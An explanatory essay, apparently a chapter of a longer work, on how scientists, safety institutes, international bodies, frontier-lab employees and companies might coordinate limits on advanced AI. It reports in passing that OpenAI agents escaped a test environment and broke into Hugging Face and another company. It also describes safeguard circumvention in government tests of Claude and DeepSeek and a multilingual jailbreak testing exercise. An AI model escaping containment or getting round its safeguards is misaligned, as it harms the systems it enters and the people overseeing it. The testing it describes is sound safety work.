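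Even findings that governments have approved don't commit them to do anything. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments signed a convention aimed at preventing dangerous climate change, but it didn't require binding emissions cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it, and China had no target. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. By the early 2020s, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

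The Council on Foreign Relations article is more hopeful, arguing that panels can spur collective action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The IPCC did help bring about the climate convention. But countries can agree on how much the earth is warming and still disagree about who should pay to stop it. The United States and China would have a similar dispute over AI, and their rivalry would intensify it.

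The ozone assessment panels had more effect largely because governments had already agreed to limits and to a procedure for tightening them when the evidence changed. The AI panels have no treaty of that kind.

### Would academies and panels push for limits?

Academies have the best reach of any scientific group. The American and Chinese academies already have ties, and their presidents personally arranged Panofsky's first meeting in 1988. The two AI panels have weaker reach in the United States, whose government supports neither.

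Their incentive to seek restraint is less certain. CISAC's members wanted arms control, but an academy as a whole has no stake in slower AI, and many of its members use AI in their own research. Panel members may personally favour a limit, as Bengio does. But if they used a panel to campaign for one, governments opposed to it could stop cooperating, and the panel would lose the broad support that makes its findings useful.

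Like individual researchers, academies and panels have little leverage. Their findings can make it embarrassing for a government to deny a danger, but Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can co-opt expert advice, reframe it or blame the experts.

Confining scientists to technical questions does not always keep politics out of their judgments. In 1959, Panofsky led the American side in technical talks with Soviet scientists on how to detect nuclear tests in space. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviets thought detection would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's view was the one its government wanted to hear. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate science from politics had essentially failed. American and Chinese experts who had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to train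 further would probably face the same political pressure.

A private committee like CISAC could still do useful work before either government wanted a limit, such as finding out which measures of AI capability both sides would accept. It would need to start early. Zhu's permanent group formed three years after Panofsky first proposed regular talks, and China stopped testing nuclear weapons five years after that.

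## Government safety institutes and new international bodies

People who test advanced AI models for governments could come to want more international cooperation, as officials of the European Coal and Steel Community did, because each new task would give them more power. Ten jurisdictions had safety institutes by February 2025, when China presented a counterpart. China founded an international organisation for AI in July 2026. Britain hopes to get agreement in 2027 on principles for keeping AI under human control.

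### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The British institute began with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It is part of the science and technology ministry. The government founded it without asking Parliament for any powers over companies, so it can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

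The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. In the autumn, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers got around most of its safeguards using publicly known methods, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

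Politicians can easily redirect an institute that was not established by statute. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the American institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept many of its functions but also became responsible for guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain had renamed its institute a few months earlier, replacing "safety" with "security".

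That September the American center published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found them less capable than the best American models and much easier to trick into obeying malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead, which suggests that careful safety testing can also serve as publicity for one side of the AI race.

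The US government has since taken more interest in what AI companies release. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, counts pre-release reviews of frontier models among America's "confusing and rapidly changing policies". These reviews restrain companies only if officials can withhold approval. A later administration could drop that power unless Congress writes it into law.

### How Chinese experts built a counterpart

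China's AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

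Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about its origins and credit a small group of well-connected experts who worked towards it for years. One of them, Xue Lan, had chaired an advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. At the time, officials cared more about stopping AI from producing politically sensitive content. Then Britain invited China to Bletchley, despite considerable controversy, and the Chinese experts saw two governments create institutes that would need foreign counterparts.

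At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Max Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese safety institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety among their goals for the next five years. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The coalition let the government avoid choosing between the groups.

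Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced the association in Paris in February 2025 and said it had government support, though it is still unclear from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues think the party's main motive was to have a voice in international discussions, but they believe the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

Much of this fits neofunctionalist theory. The British and American institutes created an opening abroad, and Chinese experts used it to gain standing at home. The Chinese government could easily agree because the association made no demands on Chinese developers. In a document they presented in Paris, the experts went further and argued that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", though the association has no means of doing that itself.

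Other Chinese officials do have such means. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit or pull ahead?*, although the rules don't cover changes that a company makes afterwards. Regulators still use these reviews mainly to control information, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' (2026) account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. If the regulators added tests for dangerous abilities, they could hold back a model without creating a new institution.

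The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's best-equipped tester. It runs a large system for comparing models and also trains advanced models itself, which gives it expertise that outside testers lack and a reason to oppose limits on capabilities. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can require another company to hand over a model before release, or that its results automatically affect whether regulators approve one.

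### A network of institutes without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Trump's election victory had already put American support in doubt. The United States had promised the network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled.

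In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits governments that dislike the word "safety", and it also fairly describes the work. Governments can support measurement whether they want AI development to speed up or slow down.

The members have mostly used their joint tests to study how to test models. In the first, in 2024, experts from several countries ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The tests covered general academic knowledge, skill in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it summarised a text. Running the same tests in several places helps the institutes find out whether their results are comparable.

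Singapore led a larger exercise whose results appeared in June 2025. The testers gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyrighted material, and others tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. People and AI models graded the answers. The safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the models. The testers found that they still needed people to check the AI graders.

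A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led tests on cyberattacks. Because the field was new, the participants focused on problems with the tests themselves more than on what the models could do.

China was not a founding member of the network and still had not joined when the members renamed it. The second testing exercise included Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. Mandarin-speaking testers elsewhere can check a model's answers but have no authority over how Chinese regulators respond to them.

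### What the High Authority could do that these bodies can't

The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had powers that none of the three national bodies received when governments set them up.

| Power | High Authority | British institute | American center | Chinese association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind companies | Yes, by majority vote | No, tests by agreement | No, tests by agreement | No |
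| Fine companies | Yes, for example for illegal pricing | No | No | No |
| Raise revenue | Yes, a levy on coal and steel | No, government budget | No, government budget | No, and no separate budget in 2025 |
| Make or propose rules | Made many rules itself | Advises ministers | Writes voluntary guidance | Advises the government |
| Who can overrule it | The Community's court; governments could refuse consent for the largest steps | Ministers | The commerce secretary and the president | Government and party leaders |

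The High Authority could fine a company that broke its price rules up to twice the value of the illegal sales. If even the High Authority could not limit coal production against the wishes of its strongest member states, a testing institute is very unlikely to limit AI against the wishes of the US or Chinese government.

The lack of an independent income like the levy may matter more than the lack of power to impose fines. An AI institute head who publicly called for a slowdown would depend on ministers for next year's funding and on companies for access to their next model. Either group could make the institute less useful by withholding its support, without closing it.

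### Why testers may be content with a fast race

Governments fund the institutes, so the institutes wouldn't lose testing fees under a limit on new models. But governments usually give an institute more money because AI is advancing quickly and looks dangerous, so a successful limit could make the institute's work seem less urgent.

Testers are also most likely to ask for what ministers can easily give. Suppose an institute can test 20 models thoroughly each year, but companies produce 30. The government could make the companies wait their turn or expand the institute by half. At the British institute's original cost, expanding would cost about $34 million a year. A company that expected $12 billion a year from a new model would lose $1 billion for each month of delay, so it would much rather help pay for more testers. The institute's managers would also get a larger organisation.

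Testers at government safety institutes have a conflict of incentives, but many of them care about more than their budgets and took the work because they fear what advanced AI could do. An institute that keeps falling behind might also come to want slower releases, because a delay would give staff the time they lack to do their job properly, and staff in that position often want less work before they want more colleagues.

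### Influence through findings

The institutes have no powers over companies, so they have to influence decisions through their findings. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which warned that people are becoming less able to see what advanced models are doing. Few outsiders have examined as many unreleased models as the institute has, so a government can't easily dismiss it as uninformed. It is also part of the British government, which makes it hard for ministers to claim they weren't told.

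Its leaders had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29 that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight and Calls for a Global 'Manchester Compact'*, 2026). They added that no reliable evidence showed that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. The next day Burnham called for an international agreement and said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

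The letter can't have been the origin of Burnham's plan, although it looks very influential if one considers only those two days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham had already said in September that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on AI. The letter may still have made his case more urgent and given him evidence that other governments would take seriously. The institute may also have warned him privately much earlier.

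Rival governments are less likely than allies to trust each other's findings. A Chinese official has reason to be suspicious of an American test that ranks American models first, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a test from a laboratory that builds Chinese models. A warning would probably be most convincing if institutes in both countries came to the same conclusion independently.

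### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international body for AI in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but the United States, Britain and the European Union did not join. Vietnam, Iran and others signed later that month, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by Yicai.

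On paper, WAICO is closer to the High Authority than any safety institute is, because it has a treaty and a permanent staff. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Council can also admit observers, so a cautious government could attend without joining.

The Council can adopt a decision that China opposes. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, two-thirds of its members must be present and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those, fewer than half the membership, could adopt a decision. However, China is the host and the only member with companies close to the frontier, so a limit it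 opposed would restrain almost nobody.

China says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and building up AI in developing countries, and Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. CEIAS observes that the organisation treats safety and governance as a matter of giving AI capabilities to countries that lack them. That is a reasonable aim for those countries, and it need not speed up frontier AI development. But the Secretariat's staff will show success by training more people and opening more centres. If they seek new powers, as officials in Europe did, it will probably be to spread AI.

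The new organisation's independence is also doubtful. Hajdari reports that Chinese ministries are supplying its staff, whereas the High Authority's members could not take instructions from any government. A government worried about Chinese influence would find it hard to accept inspections by an organisation staffed this way.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree to what he calls the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The last three are mainly shared safety work.

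Requiring human oversight could have a larger effect, particularly on AI that builds its own successors. A rule that people must understand and approve each important step would slow a company that wanted to automate its research completely, while a rule that only required a responsible person to sign off would change very little. The effect of the red line on self-improvement that Chinese and Western scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 also depends on its wording. British negotiators will come under pressure to choose the weaker wording because more countries can accept it.

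The G20 is a sensible place to try. Its members include the United States, China, the European Union, most members of the network of institutes, and Russia, Brazil and Indonesia from the Shanghai organisation. Britain presents itself as an honest broker between them. But the G20 works by consensus and has no staff to enforce what leaders sign, so governments would have to carry out the Compact at home.

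Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek retelling of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to the Compact. A "coalition of the willing", the phrase in the Greek title, would be the obvious fallback and might agree on stricter rules. But Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Without them, the Compact would bind mostly countries that don't train the most capable models.

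### Do rival bodies keep the officials apart?

An American tester can work with British and Japanese colleagues through the network of safety institutes, and a Chinese official can work with Brazilian and Russian colleagues through the Shanghai organisation, but neither body brings Americans and Chinese together. Shared committees in Europe built some trust between rivals, but two separate groups of officials could instead become loyal to competing standards.

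Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend having many overlapping bodies. Governments can try several approaches at once, and if one body stalls, others can continue. This works well for technical standards or for helping poorer countries use AI, where some countries can make progress without the rest, but much less well for limiting the most capable models. Kerry and colleagues say that no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first, and the same is probably true of limits on AI capabilities.

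Graylin and colleagues think the Shanghai organisation is intended to compete with the United Nations but that its actual programme complements the UN's. They recommend engaging with it, for example as an observer, which would keep some officials in contact. The separation is also less complete than it appears from the membership lists. Singapore, a founding member of the network, has tested models with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the United States has put the academy on a trade blacklist.

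American and Chinese officials could also cooperate without a common organisation. One proposal at the Shanghai conference was for each country to keep its own laws but recognise the other's tests and use the same definitions of incidents. Its precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The American and Soviet governments remained enemies, but both had an interest in avoiding collisions between their navies, so they set rules to prevent dangerous encounters.

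Shared tests could become a limit if each government used them in its own release decisions. Chinese regulators already review models before the public can use them, and the United States has begun its own reviews. If both governments blocked the release of any model that failed the same test, such as a test of whether it helps make a biological weapon, companies in both countries would face the same delay without a High Authority to impose it. This would be a modest restraint, because companies could still train stronger models and use them internally.

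Experts disagree about which dangers China would include. In the same account of the conference, Graylin reports that Chinese contacts were more open to cooperation against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about losing control of AI, while Triolo thinks Chinese views on losing control are beginning to change. A leading safety researcher joked there that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The American side may be harder to organise. Several Chinese participants doubted that Washington would honour an agreement, and Graylin thinks it has no office able to run one and no political coalition that would keep it going.

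## Employees of frontier companies and the July 2026 letter

Government testers see a frontier model when its developer chooses to show it. The developer's staff see it much earlier, and they can stop its training if enough of them refuse to work. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of their own work.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which would let AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

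### An option to slow down later

The signatories said that society might need the option of buying time and that the tools for it did not exist. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Such tools might measure how much computing power a company uses for research, or check that a rival country has stopped a training run. Developing them is shared safety work. A government could fund all of this work and never slow AI development, but limits on AI capabilities would be hard to enforce without the tools.

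The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that this cautious request attracted people with very different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move effort into safety research without doing less research overall. They agreed only that somebody should start work on the tools.

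Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, called the statement "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed with that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. That is probably right, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for an actual limit.

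### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 1,224 the next morning and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several of the company's co-founders signed. Other signatories included two senior executives of Google DeepMind and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and the start-up Thinking Machines (John Schulman).

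The table's launch-day counts by company come from akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Andrew Trask estimated the percentages of staff that evening from LinkedIn figures.

| Company | Signatures at launch | Estimated share of staff | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No endorsement reported |
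| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Chief executive disagreed |

Trask's figure for Google is probably too high, because it compares signatures from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. Even at Anthropic, about nine employees in ten had not signed by then. Some may not have heard of the letter in time, and others may have disagreed with it.

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. The incident probably explains many of the signatures, but it can't be the only reason for the letter. The letter doesn't mention it, and in June Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause.

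### Workers or companies?

The day after the letter was published, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers. The researchers may have drafted the letter with friends at other companies, which would be organising as workers, and OpenAI's communications department may also have edited the draft to protect the company.

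OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. It said that AI might someday advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said only that it supported the petition. Amodei, who argued in later essays for slowing down, had signed it, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with the head of their company.

Meta's 62 signatures are better evidence of independence. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. The 267 anonymous signatures at launch, almost a quarter of the total, also suggest that some people saw a risk in signing. Most came from companies whose leaders approved of the letter, so these signatories may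 have worried more about future employers or online abuse than about their managers.

The letter could therefore be both a workers' initiative and a company position, because its signatories asked nothing of the companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The signatories' answer was that a company that stopped alone would lose to its rivals. But employees could have asked their employers for steps a company can take alone, such as publishing how much of its research AI systems already do, or promising to join a slowdown if competitors do. The common text doesn't include the call for more openness of this kind that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI made in a personal comment, or Schulman's idea that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

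Some critics think outsiders directed the letter. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a student newspaper, describes a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has long worried about AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, did help organise the letter. But most successful petitions have organisers, as Monnet's Action Committee did, and an advocacy group can't make a chief scientist sign.

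### What the signatories' shares are worth

Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, and many signatories hold some. How this affects their incentives depends on who has to slow down.

Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of shares in their employer, which would lose a quarter of its value if it slowed down alone. The engineer would lose $1 million. If every competitor also had to slow down, the company would keep its customers and spend less on training new models, so the shares might fall much less or even rise. An employee with shares thus has the same reason DuPont had to prefer a worldwide limit to one on a single producer. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, cited the ozone treaty as an inspiring model in a comment on the letter.

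Critics conclude that large companies want rules that would keep newcomers out. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". The charge would be stronger if the letter had proposed licences or other costly requirements. A long slowdown could still cost employees a lot of money, because much of what investors pay for in an AI company is the hope of far more capable models.

Shares also make it expensive to leave or speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported it.

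### What employees have won before

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 what they can do when nearly all of them act. After the board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days. The employees' threat was specific, and it was aimed at a small board that could not run the company without them. Many were also about to sell some of their shares, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt.

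The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories made no threats, and they addressed a government that employs none of them. A much smaller share of OpenAI's staff signed, and no board could grant their request.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees did put a demand to their own companies. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes the employees' letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they urged both companies to resist the same pressure. They wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if employees didn't know where their counterparts stood.

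The letter let employees at each company see how many people at the other agreed with them. There is little sign that it changed either company's policy. TechRadar reported no concession, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The letter's demand also concerned military use of AI, so meeting it in full would not have slowed the development of more capable models.

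Google's staff had been more successful in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The contract was a small part of its business, so giving it up cost little. In 2025 Google dropped those promises. By then it had many competitors for military AI work, and it could easily withdraw a promise that no other company had joined.

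### Skills, resignations and testimony

Few people can direct the training of a frontier model, and some of them signed the 2026 letter. They include Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. If such people refused to start the next large training run, their employers would have trouble replacing them quickly.

One person's resignation does much less, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta speeds up Meta. To slow the whole frontier, employees of several companies would have to refuse the same work at the same time. Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted that an agreement between companies to slow down could raise antitrust problems. American law is more lenient toward workers who act together over pay and conditions, but a strike over the pace of AI might not qualify, and senior managers have less protection. None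 of the signatories has publicly proposed such a strike.

Employees' bargaining power may not last. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. In a comment on the letter, Anthropic researcher Alex Cloud described writing code personally a year earlier, but now giving Claude general instructions and letting it run the experiments. If AI systems take over most of the research, companies will need fewer people who could refuse to do it. Employees would have the least bargaining power at the moment the signatories fear most, and thezvi urged employees to organise before then.

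Smaller confrontations have continued inside the companies. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages to describe one that staff won. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported the same day that researchers at both companies wanted more say over safety.

Employees may achieve more by telling outsiders what they know. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still suspected that talk of AI's capabilities was marketing, while people inside the companies debated whether AI would escape their control in two years or in four. Testimony like this can make a danger believable, and it gives legislators specific questions to ask. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October twenty Democratic members of Congress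 wrote to Altman about safety researchers OpenAI had fired. The members asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. Being in the minority party, they could not require either, but they were asking for a real restraint, which the July letter had not done.

The government has been harder to persuade. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed the need for pacing with the White House, but in September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. The government had already held back models for other reasons. In the two months before the letter, Nolan writes, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

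### Turning the request into rules

The most detailed proposal came about a week after the letter, from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to slow down almost immediately, with very little preparation. This is compatible with the signatories' claim that the tools did not exist, because the signatories wanted to pace the whole world's frontier, which is much harder than giving orders to a few American companies.

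The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones.

A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. A company with a million chips that now uses half of them for research would go from 500,000 research chips to 50,000 for capabilities and 250,000 for safety. More of its chips would serve paying customers, which could make the limit easier for its shareholders to accept.

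Companies might disguise ordinary research as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would require them to publish nearly all the code and results from work done on the chips set aside for safety. A company that used those chips to improve its models would pay for all the work, and its competitors would get the benefit.

An alternative to dividing the chips would be a rule that companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would hardly affect a company whose models add little to its research, but it would slow one whose models were rapidly improving their successors. People who doubt that AI can improve itself quickly might accept the rule because they would expect it to have almost no effect.

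The authors prefer a system that would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling. The authors give an example of about 1% a month, which they admit is enormous compared with what regulators allow in aviation. Nobody can yet measure such a risk well, and a government could use vague estimates to punish a company it disliked.

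Politicians also took up the idea of pacing. Congressman Ted Lieu linked the letter to a bill for an AI "kill switch". On 4 September, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. They addressed the companies, as Sinofsky would have, and asked for the coordination that Schulman had hoped companies would begin on their own.

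### Colleagues in China

The launch-day list names no Chinese company among the signatories' employers, and no group of employees at a Chinese company is known to have published a similar letter. The signatories wrote to Washington about an "international effort" without naming China, but several discussed China in their comments. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at all the companies saw that the others wanted to slow down too. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter but wanted the United States to keep its advantage.

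Chinese readers heard about the letter within hours. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) was fairly sympathetic. It warned that regulation would help the largest companies but accepted that the signatories were describing a real danger. Chinese commentators were more hostile by September, after Amodei had called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on China. The industry analyst Ma Jihua said in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) that "no company will actually slow down." Ma thought that American companies wanted to stop Chinese competitors from catching up.

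A Chinese engineer who organised a similar letter would take a greater risk than an American one. Both could lose their jobs, but the Chinese engineer would have no independent union or opposition politician to turn to. Chinese authorities are wary of any group that organises without permission. In 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised food delivery riders online, and held him for almost a year. An AI engineer who joined a campaign that began in American companies could also be accused of helping the United States to contain China.

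Chinese technology workers have still managed to protest. In 2019 programmers, most of them anonymous, used GitHub, an American website for sharing code, to campaign against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. More than 200,000 users marked their support. Several Chinese companies blocked the page in their web browsers, while employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, publicly asked the company to keep it online. Two years later China's highest court declared such hours illegal. By then the government was tightening its control of technology companies for its own reasons, so the campaign may have had little to do with the ruling.

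A Chinese letter about AI would be safest if it repeated what leaders have already said. Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, so engineers could ask their government to develop ways to prevent this without contradicting official policy. Senior people can say more than engineers can. In 2024, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed the Beijing red lines, which went further than anything the American employees requested.

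The difference in protection would also matter if the two countries agreed on a limit. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, backed by harsh penalties for companies that cheat, might be enough to check how an American company uses its chips. In China, inspectors would need engineers to report their own employer to a body that included Americans, and prosecutors could treat that as leaking state secrets. An agreement would have to either protect employees who report violations in both countries or use checks on the chips themselves.

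## Frontier companies that ask to be slowed together

Steven Sinofsky responded to the employees' letter of July 2026 by saying that their companies could just stop. By the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for limits on the most advanced AI, and both companies had held back some of their own training. But neither would hold back for long unless its competitors had to do the same.

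### Why a company won't slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the field, and each can either race or slow down. The table shows what each would get in a year, in billions of dollars, minus its expected losses from AI accidents. The numbers are invented.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

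Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to slow down by itself.

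Now suppose that a government imposes a $5 billion fine on any company that races, and that its inspectors catch every violation. If B slows, A gets $5 billion by racing and $8 billion by slowing. If B races, A loses $1 billion by racing and gains $1 billion by slowing. Slowing is now the better choice either way, and both companies should welcome the law because it raises each one's payoff from $4 billion to $8 billion.

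If inspectors catch only half of all violations, a company that races pays an average fine of $2.5 billion. A would still slow if it trusted B to slow, because slowing would be worth $8 billion to it and racing $7.5 billion. But if A expected B to race, A would race too, because racing would be worth $1.5 billion and slowing only $1 billion. A rumour that B was cheating could then restart the race.

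A third company, C, can undo the agreement if the law doesn't cover it. C races, takes customers from A and B, and leaves everyone exposed to much of the original danger. Suppose A and B now get 2 each if they both slow and 3 each if they both race. The fine might still stop either of them from cheating, but both would want the government to repeal it. How soon C has this effect depends on how far behind it is. If C needs a year to catch up, A and B can slow down for a few months without giving many customers a reason to leave.

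### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its competitors did. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to *What's Happening Now*, the new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, and constrains it much less than the old one did.

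Anthropic replaced a promise to limit capabilities, which it might never have had to act on, with one that only adds checks. One could expect this change from a company in a close race. But a promise to match rivals doesn't get anyone to slow down, because if every company makes it, nobody has to go first.

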